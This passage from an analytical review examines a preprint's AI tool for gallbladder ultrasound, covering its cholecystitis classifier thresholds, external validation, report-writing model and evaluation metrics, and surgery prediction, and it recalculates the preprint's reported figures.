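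| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

The classifier misses 72 of the 85 cholecystitis cases. A negative result also barely lowers the probability of cholecystitis, from 8.5% among all patients to 7.4% among unflagged patients.

Of the 33 flagged patients, 13 have the condition, so the precision is about 40%. The preprint gives 29.8%, which is inconsistent with its other figures. A precision of 29.8% would require about 31 false alarms instead of 20, which would lower the specificity to 96.6%. Other rows have the same problem. For gallstones, the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity imply a precision of 90%, but the preprint gives 83.6%. The discrepancy does not affect the number of missed cholecystitis cases, which does not depend on the precision.

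The preprint's tables also give different figures for how well the classifier ranks these patients. The AUROC for cholecystitis is 0.776 in the main results, 0.778 in the comparison with ResNet-50 and 0.826 in the comparison between hospitals. The prevalence figures differ slightly too, so the tables may come from different training runs or different sets of test patients.

The threshold causes most of the missed cases. An AUROC of 0.776 means the scores contain far more information than the 33 flags. The table below estimates how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause, assuming that the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, the sensitivity at the classifier's specificity would be 17%, close to the actual 15.6%.

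| Threshold | Cases detected (of 85) | False alarms (of 915) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the preprint (0.19) | 13 | 20 | 40% |
| Lower, for 50% sensitivity | about 43 | about 130 | 25% |
| Lower, for 71% sensitivity | about 60 | about 276 | 18% |
| Lower, for 90% sensitivity | about 77 | about 533 | 13% |

Huang and colleagues found that human operators had a sensitivity of 71%, the same as in the third row, and a specificity of 85%. At that specificity, people would raise about 137 false alarms, half as many as the classifier, although most of the studies behind those figures used a different reference standard. If the higher AUROC of 0.826 is correct, the classifier would raise about 200 false alarms.

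The developers' results suggest that better thresholds exist. In the comparison with ResNet-50, the F1 score is 0.291 for cholecystitis and 0.360 for fluid around the gallbladder, compared with 0.202 and 0.131 in the main results. The AUROCs for these conditions hardly differ between the two tables, so different thresholds probably account for most of the difference in F1 scores.

The right threshold depends on how a hospital uses the flag. A radiologist who examines every scan anyway can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the gallbladder again, which is a reason to set the threshold well below 0.19. If the hospital used the flag to summon a surgeon, 276 false alarms for every 60 cases would be too many.

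### Results at other hospitals

The macro AUROC fell from 0.826 at Johns Hopkins to 0.781 at Stanford and 0.667 at Second Xiangya Hospital in China. A caption in the preprint describes performance as "stable across datasets," but the discussion section describes a gap, especially for the Chinese hospital. The number of patients with each condition is in parentheses below, and results based on fewer patients are less certain.

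| Condition | Johns Hopkins | Stanford | Second Xiangya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallstones | 0.895 | 0.886 (45 of 108) | 0.689 (245 of 257) |
| Gallbladder wall thickening | 0.823 | 0.795 (24) | 0.555 (137) |
| Fatty liver | 0.904 | 0.781 (47) | 0.728 (108) |
| Cirrhosis | 0.895 | 0.775 (8) | 0.629 (4) |
| Ascites | 0.904 | 0.977 (8) | 0.794 (7) |
| Cholecystitis | 0.826 | 0.548 (5) | 0.570 (257) |

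At Stanford, the AUROC for cholecystitis was barely better than chance, but only five patients had the condition. Moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUROC by 0.2. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.81. This is too wide to tell whether the classifier failed at Stanford or did about as well as in the main Johns Hopkins results, where the AUROC was 0.776.

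The Chinese AUROC for cholecystitis, 0.570, has no useful meaning. At the stated prevalence of 100%, there are no patients without the condition to compare, so the AUROC is undefined. The published values could have arisen if one of the 257 patients lacked the label and scored lower than 146 of the other 256. That would give exactly the preprint's AUROC of 0.570 and average precision of 0.998, but the AUROC would then describe only where that one patient ranked.

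A single patient also raises the Chinese average. Only one person in that group had a pleural effusion, and the classifier ranked that person first, which gives an AUROC of 1.000. The average for the 16 conditions other than pleural effusion and cholecystitis is 0.647.

The result for gallbladder wall thickening at Second Xiangya is the clearest evidence that the drop is real. It is much more reliable because it comes from 137 patients with thickening and 120 without. The classifier had almost no ability to recognize a thick wall there, with an AUROC of 0.555 (approximate confidence interval 0.48 to 0.63).

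### Why accuracy fell

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in patients, scanning habits and ultrasound manufacturers. They did not test these causes separately, but the pattern of results provides some evidence about them.

At Stanford, the classifier remained accurate for gallstones, ascites and pleural effusion, which show up as bright stones or black fluid. Its accuracy fell more for fatty liver, cirrhosis and increased liver brightness, which depend on the shade and texture of the liver. A sonographer can make the same liver look brighter or darker by adjusting the machine, and manufacturers process the image differently. A classifier trained on images from one hospital's machines could easily misjudge a fatty liver scanned at another hospital.

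The choice of patients probably explains part of the lower AUROC in the Chinese data. At Johns Hopkins, most patients without a thick gallbladder wall do not have cholecystitis either. Every Second Xiangya patient has cholecystitis, so the classifier has to distinguish inflamed gallbladders with thick walls from inflamed gallbladders without them. This is harder, so the AUROC would fall even if the machines and scanning methods were identical.

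The Chinese cases also have far fewer images each, and differences in how radiologists write reports could affect the labels. Because these differences occur together, the test cannot show which one a developer should fix first. Guo and colleagues suggest training methods that make a model less sensitive to the source of its images, or training at several hospitals without pooling their data. Running the classifier on Johns Hopkins scans cut to 12 images each would be a simple way to measure the effect of having fewer images.

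The thresholds may also work less well at another hospital. If a different machine lowers all the scores slightly, the AUROC stays the same but the classifier flags fewer patients. Guo and colleagues report no sensitivity or specificity for the two outside hospitals, so the number of missed cases there is unknown. A hospital adopting the tool would need to check the thresholds on its own scans.

### Other ways to detect cholecystitis

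*Exploring Deep Learning Applications using Ultrasound Single View Cines* (Ge, Jang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from UMass Chan Medical School, addressed a narrower question. It used 266 cine loops from 186 emergency patients, each showing the gallbladder lengthwise. The patients had a normal gallbladder, gallstones that needed no urgent treatment, or acute cholecystitis. The researchers split each loop into 12-frame segments, used a model to classify each segment, and labeled the whole loop cholecystitis if any segment was classified that way.

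This rule keeps a brief but informative view from being missed among normal frames, though a longer loop is more likely to produce a false alarm. The model distinguished cholecystitis from the other two groups with 82% accuracy. About 72% of all the loops did not show cholecystitis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be about 72% accurate.

Ge and colleagues took their labels from the final clinical diagnosis, a better standard than the radiology report alone, but they tested the model on only about 53 loops. They also randomly assigned loops, rather than patients, to the training and test sets. Many patients had more than one loop, so loops from the same patient may have been in both sets, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

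*Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* reviews AI for the form of cholecystitis in which gallbladder tissue dies, and found no model that detects it from ultrasound images. According to the review, ultrasound is much harder for AI than CT because image quality depends on the operator and hospitals standardize the scan less. Some researchers also use CT to diagnose acute cholecystitis in general. *Slice-Level Deep Learning Classification of Acute Cholecystitis on Contrast-Enhanced CT*, for example, compares six networks on images from one center.

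Other methods leave the image reading to people and combine their findings with clinical information. The traditional rule, gallstones plus a positive Murphy sign, once had a reported precision of 92%. *Diagnosis of Acute Cholecystitis* (Patel and Kamaya, 2023) reports that nobody has reproduced such figures and that the rule misses up to 76% of cases in practice. The Tokyo Guidelines, an international standard, require evidence from the examination, blood tests and imaging. Their sensitivity was 91.2% and their specificity 96.9% in one validation study, according to *Developing a Simple Score for Diagnosis of Acute Cholecystitis*. The same paper reports that about 28% of patients have neither fever nor a raised white blood cell count.

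Maitray Patel and four colleagues published a risk calculator in *Abdominal Radiology* in 2026. It continues work by Patel, Sill and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of an algorithm for diagnosing acute cholecystitis*, who had also combined clinical and ultrasound signs. RadAtHand's *Acute Cholecystitis Calculator Based on Ultrasound and Clinical Parameters* describes the 11 inputs of the new version:

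- Four come from the patient: age, sex, white blood cell count and the Murphy sign, which the user can mark as uncertain.
- Five come from the scan: the gallbladder's width, wall and contents, any irregular collection of fluid beside it, and the peak speed of blood in the artery that supplies the liver.
- The last two record whether imaging has revealed another cause for the symptoms, or anything else that raises concern about cholecystitis.

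The calculator places each patient in one of four risk groups. RadAtHand reports how many patients in each group of the study had acute cholecystitis:

| Risk group | Share with acute cholecystitis |
|---|---|
| Practically excluded | 0.2% |
| Reduced | 8.2% |
| Elevated | 28.2% |
| Substantially elevated | 60.0% |

Within the highest group, further signs identify patients with a cholecystitis rate of about 91%. The lowest group is just as useful, since only 1 patient in 500 has cholecystitis and a doctor can look for another cause of the pain. Among patients the tool does not flag, about 1 in 14 has cholecystitis.

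The comparison is not entirely fair to the tool, because Patel's group measured these rates in the same patients whose data they used to build the calculator, and such rates are usually worse in new patients. The calculator also requires a person to interpret the gallbladder wall and contents and to measure the blood flow, which is much of the work the tool is supposed to take over. But the single artery measurement by Srivastava and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.77, ranked patients about as well as the classifier.

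The calculator also uses age, sex, the white blood cell count and the Murphy sign, which are absent from the classifier's 32 frames. The developers could add them to the classifier as extra inputs. Replacing the single yes-or-no threshold with several risk groups would be even simpler, because it would need no new training. The classifier already produces a score for every patient, so the developers could report how often cholecystitis occurs at each level of that score.

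## Writing the report

The second stage of the tool turns the 32 frames into text. A radiologist's report covers more than the classifier's 18 conditions. It may include the length of the kidney, the position of a cyst, or the part of the pancreas hidden by gas. The developers trained a vision-language model to draft such text, using reports by radiologists at Johns Hopkins.

### From frames to words

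A vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns each small square of a frame into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts those lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted images and a written instruction as one sequence and continues it with the report, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

*EchoVLM* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this design for an ultrasound model built on Qwen2-VL, the predecessor of the tool's model. Each square is 14 pixels wide, so a frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 256 squares. Qwen's projector merges every four squares into one token, leaving 64 tokens per frame and at most 2,048 per scan. Unlike the classifier, the language model keeps the frames separate and in sequence, so in principle it could follow a stone that rolls from one frame to the next.

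During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training raises the probability of the one the radiologist used. Ghafoor, Seo and colleagues (2027), in *SMILE*, a study of liver ultrasound, give the standard loss for one report:

loss = −[log p(y_1 | x, π) + log p(y_2 | x, π, y_1) + … + log p(y_T | x, π, y_1, …, y_T−1)]

Here x stands for the images, π for the instruction, and y_1 to y_T for the tokens of the radiologist's report. Suppose the report reads "The gallbladder contains stones." If the model, given the first three words, assigns "stones" a probability of 0.6, that token adds 0.51 to the loss. A probability of 0.05 would add 3.0.

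The loss weights every token equally. In a report of 150 tokens, perhaps ten depend on whether the gallbladder is diseased, and much of the rest is template wording that a model can predict without the images. A model can therefore greatly reduce its loss by learning how Johns Hopkins radiologists phrase their reports.

The trained model writes a draft one token at a time, and it does not go back to revise. If it writes "no" before "stones," later sentences will tend to fit a healthy gallbladder.

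### The candidates and their training material

Guo and colleagues compared three main candidates. One was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters (learned numbers). The other two paired the image encoder from M3D, a model for three-dimensional medical scans, with a language model, either Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) or Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion). Guo and colleagues also name a fourth model, Otter, as a baseline but give no scores for it.

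M3D may be poorly suited to ultrasound. The slices in a CT scan are a fixed distance apart, but a sonographer tilts and slides the probe by hand, so the distance and angle between ultrasound frames vary.

The developers trained all the candidates on 8,269 cases. For each case, they supplied the 32 frames with an instruction to write a diagnostic report, and used the Findings section of the radiologist's report, the descriptive part, as the correct answer. They did not include the Impression, where the radiologist sums up the likely diagnosis, although a diagnosis such as gallstones often appears in both sections.

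The developers added yes-or-no questions about the 13 most common labels. These make up for a weakness of the ordinary loss, because each answer is a single word and the whole loss for that question depends on the finding. But cholecystitis is 14th in the preprint's frequency list, just behind fluid around the right lung. If the developers chose the 13 labels from that list, the model was never trained on the question of whether the gallbladder was inflamed. They did not report training a model without the questions, so it is unknown how much the questions helped.

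It is also unclear how much the report writer relies on the classifier. The preprint describes the draft as conditioned on the classifier's predictions, but does not list those predictions among the training material. This matters for cholecystitis because the classifier misses most cases at its chosen threshold. The report writer could catch some of those cases if it worked from the frames alone, but would repeat the misses if it followed the classifier.

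### Low-rank adaptation

Retraining all 7 billion parameters would take a great deal of computing power, and with only 8,269 cases the model might memorize reports instead of learning from them. The developers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a frozen weight matrix W_0 with d rows and d columns, the adapted matrix is

W = W_0 + (α/r) × B × A

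A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r is the rank. Multiplying an input by A reduces it to r numbers, and multiplying those by B expands them back to d numbers. The number α sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so training begins with the original model.

The developers set r to 16 and α to 32, which doubles the correction. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a typical square matrix has 3,584 rows and columns, or 12.8 million numbers. A and B together have 114,688, less than 1% of that.

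Qwen trained for three epochs (passes through the data), with an update after every eight examples, or about 3,100 updates if each case is one example. The two M3D models had the same rank and alpha but trained for five epochs at half the learning rate, after a separate phase that matched the image encoder to the language model. A difference between Qwen and the M3D models could therefore come from the encoder, the language model or the training schedule.

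These LoRA settings are common. Yan and colleagues used the same rank and alpha for their ultrasound model, and Ghafoor and colleagues chose them for one of their models after trying ranks from 4 to 32.

### How a wrong sentence can score well

Guo and colleagues scored each draft by comparing it with the radiologist's report on the same scan. Most of their measures count shared words. An invented pair of sentences shows the problem with this:

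- Radiologist: There are no gallstones in the gallbladder.
- Draft: There are gallstones in the gallbladder.

The draft says the opposite of the report. Under the standard formulas, it scores as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | Score for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | Share of the draft's words found in the report, lowered if the draft is shorter | 0.85 |
| BLEU-4 | The same for runs of one, two, three and four words, combined | 0.51 |
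| ROUGE-1 | Share of the report's words found in the draft | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest series of words that both contain in the same order | 0.92 |
| METEOR | Shared words, including synonyms and other word forms, with a deduction for broken order | 0.85 |

All six words of the draft appear in the radiologist's sentence, so its BLEU-1 is slightly below a perfect score only because the draft is one word shorter. Its BLEU-4 of 0.51 is higher than any candidate's average at any of the three hospitals.

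BERT-F1, also called BERTScore, compares meaning more loosely. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and the measure pairs each word with its closest match in the other text. This gives credit for "enlarged liver" where the radiologist wrote "hepatomegaly." In the invented pair, though, six of seven words match exactly, which raises the score. Any text on the right subject also scores fairly high. In Ghafoor and colleagues' tests, a small model that mentioned only 5% of the clinical findings still had a BERTScore of 0.81.

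FORTE, a method first used for brain CT reports, counts only medical keywords. Guo and colleagues made a keyword list for RUQ ultrasound in four categories: degree ("mild," "thickened"), landmark ("gallbladder," "wall"), feature ("stone," "fluid") and impression ("cholecystitis," "cirrhosis"). For each category, they calculated an F1 score by comparing the keywords in the draft with those in the report, then averaged the four scores.

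The list treats "no," "not," "absent" and "negative" as one keyword and does not link it to a finding. If the radiologist writes "No gallstones. The wall is thickened," and the draft says "Gallstones. The wall is not thickened," every keyword matches even though both findings are wrong. The list also includes words with little clinical content, such as "report," "portion" and "size," which template text could supply. It contains no numbers, so keyword matching misses wrong measurements. This is a serious gap for this tool because its image preparation probably removes the depth scale needed for measurements.

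DocLens is the only one of these measures that checks whole statements. It uses Llama 3, a language model, to split the draft into separate claims and look for support for each one in the radiologist's report. It should reject "there are gallstones" if the radiologist wrote that there are none. But Llama 3 can make mistakes too, and Guo and colleagues do not report having people check its results.

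### Scores at the three hospitals

The table gives one measure of each kind, averaged over three runs. All three scales go from 0 to 1.

| Hospital and measure | Qwen | M3D with Llama | M3D with Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, BLEU-4 | 0.394 | 0.266 | 0.275 |
| Johns Hopkins, FORTE | 0.656 | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| Johns Hopkins, DocLens | 0.609 | 0.450 | 0.448 |
| Stanford, BLEU-4 | 0.155 | 0.134 | 0.146 |
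| Stanford, FORTE | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.539 |
| Stanford, DocLens | 0.547 | 0.382 | 0.391 |
| Second Xiangya, BLEU-4 | 0.274 | 0.079 | 0.131 |
| Second Xiangya, FORTE | 0.618 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| Second Xiangya, DocLens | 0.384 | 0.316 | 0.311 |

Qwen was clearly the best at Johns Hopkins, and the developers used its drafts when they asked radiologists to judge the reports. The M3D models with Llama and Phi were about equally good there, although Llama has twice as many parameters. A bigger language model would probably not have made M3D as good as Qwen.

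The preprint says Qwen kept its advantage at both outside hospitals, and a caption says it had the highest scores on every dataset. That is wrong for Stanford, where Qwen had the lowest FORTE and METEOR scores of the three models. The FORTE averages there are close enough to count as a tie, given only 108 cases. The gap is wider on diagnosis keywords alone, where Qwen scored 0.552, Llama 0.621, and Phi 0.593. Yet Qwen led easily on DocLens. Qwen would get this combination of scores if it wrote mostly safe statements about normal organs and named fewer diagnoses, though the scores alone cannot confirm this.

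Which outside hospital was harder also depends on the measure. Qwen's drafts scored higher on wording at Second Xiangya, in China, than at Stanford, with a BLEU-4 of 0.274 compared with 0.155 and a BERT-F1 of 0.938 compared with 0.895. But their DocLens score, which measures the claims in the drafts, was much lower at Second Xiangya, at 0.384 compared with 0.547.

The choice of patients probably explains part of this. Nearly all the Second Xiangya patients have both cholecystitis and gallstones, so a model that named both conditions every time would match most of the diagnosis keywords. Qwen's score for those keywords was higher at Second Xiangya (0.731) than at Johns Hopkins (0.638), even though the classifier did worst on the Chinese scans. Translation may also matter. The FORTE list is in English, so the Chinese reports must have been in English when the developers scored them, and translated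 reports may have more uniform wording than the originals.

### What a DocLens score of 0.61 means

The preprint calls the DocLens score "recall" in its results and "precision" in its methods. Suppose both the draft and the radiologist's report contain 20 claims:

- If the score is precision, the radiologist's report supports about 12 of the draft's 20 claims, and the other eight are wrong or at least absent from the report.
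- If it is recall, about 12 of the radiologist's 20 claims appear in the draft, and the draft leaves out or contradicts the other eight.

The score is more likely to be precision, because the methods section describes the calculation step by step, starting with the claims in the draft. If so, the score does not count omissions. A draft that said only "The liver is normal in size" would get a perfect score if that were true, even if the patient had an inflamed gallbladder.

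An unsupported claim may still be correct. For example, the draft may mention a small cyst that the radiologist saw but did not bother to report. Errors also differ in seriousness, and the preprint does not break the score down by type of claim. The unsupported 39% could be mostly kidney measurements or mostly missed and invented disease, and a radiologist would have to check a draft very differently in each case.

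Two comparisons would make the score of 0.61 easier to interpret. Scoring a fixed report that describes an unremarkable scan for every patient would show how much of the score comes from the template and from organs that are normal in most people. Scoring a second radiologist's report on the same scan in the same way would show how much two experts differ, since they would not make identical claims either. Guo and colleagues report neither comparison, and without the second, no measurement supports their statement that the drafts are "approaching the standard of expert radiology reporting".

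### Other ultrasound report writers

Several groups built similar systems in 2025 and 2026, mostly with more data. EchoVLM, first posted in 2025 and published in July 2026, was trained on 208,941 cases from 15 hospitals. It covers seven parts of the body, and its liver category includes gallbladder disease. EchoVLM keeps the original network as a frozen expert and adds new experts. One of the new experts processes every token, and a routing step sends each token to two of the others. This design is meant to add knowledge of ultrasound without overwriting what the original network had learned.

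EchoVLM's average BLEU-1 across the seven areas was 53.9 on a scale of 100. Qwen2-VL, trained on the same reports without the extra experts, reached 46.3. But Lingshu, a general medical model, reached 52.8 after the same kind of training, and its BERTScore was slightly better than EchoVLM's. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come simply from training on ultrasound reports. Before this training, Qwen2-VL's BLEU-1 was only 6.4, partly because its reports did not follow the expected format. EchoVLM's developers warn that word overlap is an imperfect guide to clinical correctness, and they also checked the individual findings.

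LUMI, which Yan and colleagues released in July 2026, works more like the tool. It takes all the images from an examination, 12 on average, and writes one report covering every organ. It uses Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer and smaller model from the same family as the tool's. A language model scores the content by comparing the abnormalities in the draft one by one with those in the radiologist's report. LUMI's F1 score on this test was 0.705. A version with half as many parameters scored 0.614, and one with twice as many did no better than the 4B version.

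Yan and colleagues also trained LUMI on a quarter, half and three quarters of their data. With relatively little data, its BERTScore was already competitive, but its clinical F1 score was much lower and was still rising at the full 1.46 million examinations. The tool's report writer was trained on far fewer examinations. Its BERT-F1 of 0.949 and DocLens score of 0.609 fit the same pattern, and more scans would probably improve its factual accuracy more than its style.

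A report can score well on wording and still differ from the radiologist's in important ways, as one of LUMI's breast reports shows. The radiologist described several nodules in the right breast, the largest about 0.6 centimeters across with clear edges, and recommended routine follow-up. LUMI described one nodule of about 0.8 centimeters in nearly the same place, but with blurred edges and an irregular shape. It put the nodule in a more suspicious category and recommended another scan with injected contrast. The sentences about the milk ducts, the other breast and the lymph nodes were almost the same in both reports.

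Yan and colleagues warn that LUMI may invent findings when much of the examination is missing, because it was trained on complete sets of images. The tool could do the same, since its training reports describe the liver, gallbladder, kidney and pancreas, but the 32 frames may not show all of them. A model that has always written a sentence about the kidney is likely to write one even when the kidney isn't visible.

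SMILE, which will appear at a computer vision conference in January 2027, takes a different approach suited to small datasets. Three models analyze the same liver scan. One describes its appearance, one suggests what disease may be present, and one answers a fixed list of questions. A fourth model removes statements that the image does not support and merges the rest into a report. On a public collection of 1,183 liver images, the system had an F1 score of 0.82 for clinical keywords, compared with 0.73 for the best alternative. It took 74 seconds per case, about three times as long as a single model of similar size.

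The judge did not help on every dataset. On a second dataset of 286 patients with biopsy results, Ghafoor and colleagues found that SMILE answered 48% of the test questions correctly, while one of the single models answered 56% correctly. Still, the tool already has the parts for a simple version of this idea. Its classifier and report writer assess the same scan, so the software could alert the radiologist whenever the draft includes "no gallstones" but the classifier's score for gallstones is high.

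### General-purpose models

These systems would be unnecessary if a general-purpose model could read the scans without special training. In September 2026, *Ultrag-Bench* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues) tested 14 models on ultrasound images from 40 public collections. People had outlined organs or abnormalities on the images. The models answered questions about the images, marked the region that supported each answer, and wrote short descriptions.

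| Model | Correct answers | Correct answer and correct region | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 36.3% | 6.1% | 35.8% |
| Claude-4.5 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 2.1% | 32.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (open model) | 36.8% | 0.8% | 31.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B with UltraSAM3 | 59.7% | 45.3% | 66.9% |

A region counted as correct if its overlap with the true outline was at least half of the area the two covered together. GPT-5.4 met both conditions for only about one in six of its correct answers. The same open model did far better, even without further training, when UltraSAM3, a separate program for outlining structures in ultrasound images, supplied the outlines. The group that made the benchmark also made UltraSAM3, so any overlap between its training images and the test images would exaggerate the gain.

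The test provides little evidence about diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the reference descriptions from the outlines and did not allow the descriptions to mention any disease. A typical sentence gives a kidney's position and its size in pixels. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the ones in the table, so the figures may already understate what general-purpose models can do.

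Fuller reports can contain more basic mistakes than a blurred edge. For the breast examination described above, Yan and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, write a report. The report described a suspicious mass in the left breast and recommended considering a biopsy, but the radiologist had found no definite mass there.

A shortage of ultrasound in the training data is one likely cause. *Ultrasound-CLIP* (Jin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that ultrasound images made up between 0.01% and about 5% of each of five large public collections of medical images with text. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their full training data, so we can only guess whether their models have the same gap.

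### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

The tool's BLEU-1 score at Johns Hopkins is 0.59, and EchoVLM's for liver reports is 0.58. These scores are not directly comparable because the models wrote about different patients for different hospitals. The score also depends heavily on how predictable the reports are. EchoVLM scored 0.76 on heart reports, 0.51 on breast reports and 0.30 on blood vessel reports.

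Measures with the same name can also differ. Guo and colleagues report a BERT-F1 of 0.949, and She and colleagues report BERTScores of around 71 out of 100. The untrained models in the second study score as low as 14, which suggests that She and colleagues used a version of the measure with a baseline shifted close to zero. The clinical F1 scores differ even more. LUMI's counts abnormalities that a language model matched, SMILE's counts keywords about the appearance of the liver, and the tool's FORTE score counts keywords of every kind, including "no."

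Ranking the models requires running them on the same scans and scoring their drafts in the same way. Yan and colleagues did this for LUMI and EchoVLM, and LUMI scored higher in all five types of examination. But the test cases came from the same collection as LUMI's training data, while the hospitals and report styles were new to EchoVLM. A fairer test would use scans from a hospital that supplied no training data for either model.

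## Predicting who has the gallbladder removed

The last stage of the tool predicts, with a yes or no, whether a patient will need a cholecystectomy. Surgeons do not operate on every patient with an inflamed gallbladder, and when they do, they usually have days to arrange it. The CU Anschutz release nevertheless presents the prediction as a way to find patients who need surgery right away.

### When guidelines advise surgery

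The standard treatment for acute cholecystitis is laparoscopic (keyhole) cholecystectomy. The *2020 World Society of Emergency Surgery updated guidelines* (Pisano, Allievi and colleagues, 2020) recommend operating as soon as possible, within seven days of admission and ten days of the first symptoms. If that is not possible, they suggest waiting until at least six weeks after the patient first sought care. NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England, advises surgery within a week of diagnosis.

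Pisano and colleagues reviewed 14 trials, with 1,240 patients in total, that compared early with delayed surgery. Early surgery shortened the total hospital stay by about four days, and death rates did not differ. Another trial, with 618 patients, found more serious complications when surgeons operated between one and six weeks after admission than when they operated within a day.

Delay also seems to make the operation riskier. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* cites a Swedish registry in which surgeons injured the bile duct in 0.17% of operations on the day of admission and 0.93% of those five or more days later. Some of that rise may be because sicker patients waited longer. The same review cites a pooled analysis in which surgery within 24 hours of admission reduced complications only if the symptoms had begun less than 72 hours earlier. These findings favor operating promptly,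 but few patients need an operation within hours. Those who do include patients whose gallbladder has burst and spread infection through the abdomen, for whom Kolokotronis (2026) describes emergency surgery as the standard treatment.

The guidelines differ on patients for whom surgery is risky. The Tokyo Guidelines grade an attack as mild (I), moderate (II) or severe (III), and grade III means at least one organ has stopped working properly (*The Effect of Lumen-Apposing Metal Stent (LAMS) in Acute Cholecystitis*). According to *Reappraisal of Real‐World Management of Acute Cholecystitis in Elderly Patients*, the 2018 edition recommends immediate surgery for fairly young, fit patients with grade I or II, and treatment without surgery followed by a later operation for patients with grade III or several other illnesses. For those who cannot have early surgery, *Tokyo Guidelines 2018* (2018)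 recommends draining the gallbladder and removing it after they recover.

Pisano and colleagues prefer surgery even for most high-risk patients. They rely mainly on the randomized CHOCOLATE trial, in which such patients had fewer major complications after surgery than after drainage. They advise against laparoscopic surgery for patients who are in septic shock or cannot have an anesthetic, and reserve drainage for patients who cannot have surgery. By contrast, *Percutaneous cholecystostomy for acute cholecystitis in patients with cirrhosis* describes drainage as the recommended first treatment for high-risk patients.

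The benefit of surgery is not settled even for milder attacks. In *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol*, Huo, Morales Conde and colleagues (2025) set out to compare surgery with conservative treatment for grades I and II. The association has since completed that guideline, which is discussed on its podcast in Inside Surgery's *Cholecystitis Guideline*. According to NICE, patients with gallstones but no symptoms need no treatment.

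A surgeon therefore needs to know how severe the attack is, when it began, what other illnesses the patient has and whether they want an operation. An ultrasound report contains little of this information.

### The experiment

Guo and colleagues used ICD diagnosis codes to select 2,170 Johns Hopkins patients. They randomly assigned 1,736 of them to a training set and kept 434 for testing. Procedure codes in the medical records showed which patients had a cholecystectomy (about 15%).

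The predictions came from Llama 3, the language model family that also labeled the reports. The developers used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains some solved examples followed by a new case, instead of retraining the model for this task. A prompt has room for only a few examples, so most of the 1,736 training patients were probably not used. For each new patient, the prompt also included demographic details, diagnosis codes and the text of a radiology report, and the model had to answer "Yes" or "No."

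An overview in the preprint also describes feeding the classifier's image data into this stage, but the experiment itself lists only text. Guo and colleagues ran it once with the radiologists' reports and once with the tool's drafts, and repeated both versions with some of the inputs removed:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy, radiologist's report | Recall, radiologist's report | Accuracy, AI report | Recall, AI report |
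|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient details | 0.869 | 0.126 | 0.868 | 0.128 |
| Patient details and codes | 0.890 | 0.515 | 0.814 | 0.500 |
| Patient details and report | 0.787 | 0.431 | 0.794 | 0.438 |
| All three | 0.843 | 0.665 | 0.718 | 0.602 |

Accuracy is the share of all 434 answers that were right, and recall is the share of operations that the model predicted. The first two rows contain no report, so the two halves of each row should match.

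### Right and wrong answers among 434 patients

Guo and colleagues claim in their preprint's abstract that the tool identified patients requiring surgery "with high precision." They do not report the precision, but their other figures are enough to estimate it.

If 15% of the 434 test patients had surgery, that is 65 operations. With AI reports, a recall of 0.602 means that the model predicted 39 of them and missed 26. An accuracy of 0.718 means that about 312 answers were right. Taking away the 39 correct "yes" answers leaves 273 correct "no" answers among the 369 patients who had no operation. The other 96 were false alarms. The same calculation works for the radiologists' reports:

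| | AI report | Radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| Operations predicted | 39 | 43 |
| Operations missed | 26 | 22 |
| False alarms | 96 | 46 |
| Correct "no" answers | 273 | 323 |
| Precision | 29% | 48% |

With the tool's own reports, 29% of "yes" answers were correct. That is about twice the rate expected from picking patients at random, so the answers are informative. After a "no," the chance of an operation falls from 15% to about 9%.

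The 29% is also close to the highest precision that the results allow. With patient details alone, the model missed 87.4% of the operations and was wrong about 13.1% of all patients. Each missed operation is one of those errors, so at most 15% of the patients had surgery (13.1/87.4). If the true share were 10%, the precision with AI reports would be about 20%.

Guo and colleagues write that selecting patients by code raised the share who had surgery from less than 1% of the overall group to about 15%. But 15% of 2,170 is about 325 operations, which would be 3.5% of the 9,189 Johns Hopkins cases, not less than 1%. Either one of the percentages is wrong or the "overall" group was much larger than the group used in the rest of the study.

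Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a program that always answered "no" would be right for 369 of the 434 patients, or 85%. All four versions that included a report had lower accuracy than that. Guo and colleagues write that the model did best with all inputs combined, which is true of recall but not of accuracy.

### How much the reports helped

Adding a radiologist's report to the patient details and codes let the model correctly predict about ten more operations, but also produced about 30 more false alarms. Adding an AI report let it predict about seven more operations but doubled the false alarms from 48 to 96, so a surgeon would have to consider about seven more patients who did not have surgery for each additional one who did.

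The results without codes are more favorable to the tool. The AI reports did as well as the radiologists' reports on both measures, and both kinds of report were far more informative than patient details alone. This is the best evidence for the developers' claim that the drafts can replace human reports in this task. It is hard to explain why the drafts would do so much worse once the model also had the codes.

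Random variation may explain part of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of report, which is about 54 patients with all inputs. The prompts with only patient details and codes contained the same information in both halves of the experiment, yet their accuracy was 0.890 in one and 0.814 in the other, a difference of about 33 patients. Changes to the solved examples in the prompt, or randomness in the model's choice of words, could cause differences like these. Guo and colleagues give no confidence intervals or spread between runs for this experiment. The difference in recall, 0.665 against 0.602, is only four operations.

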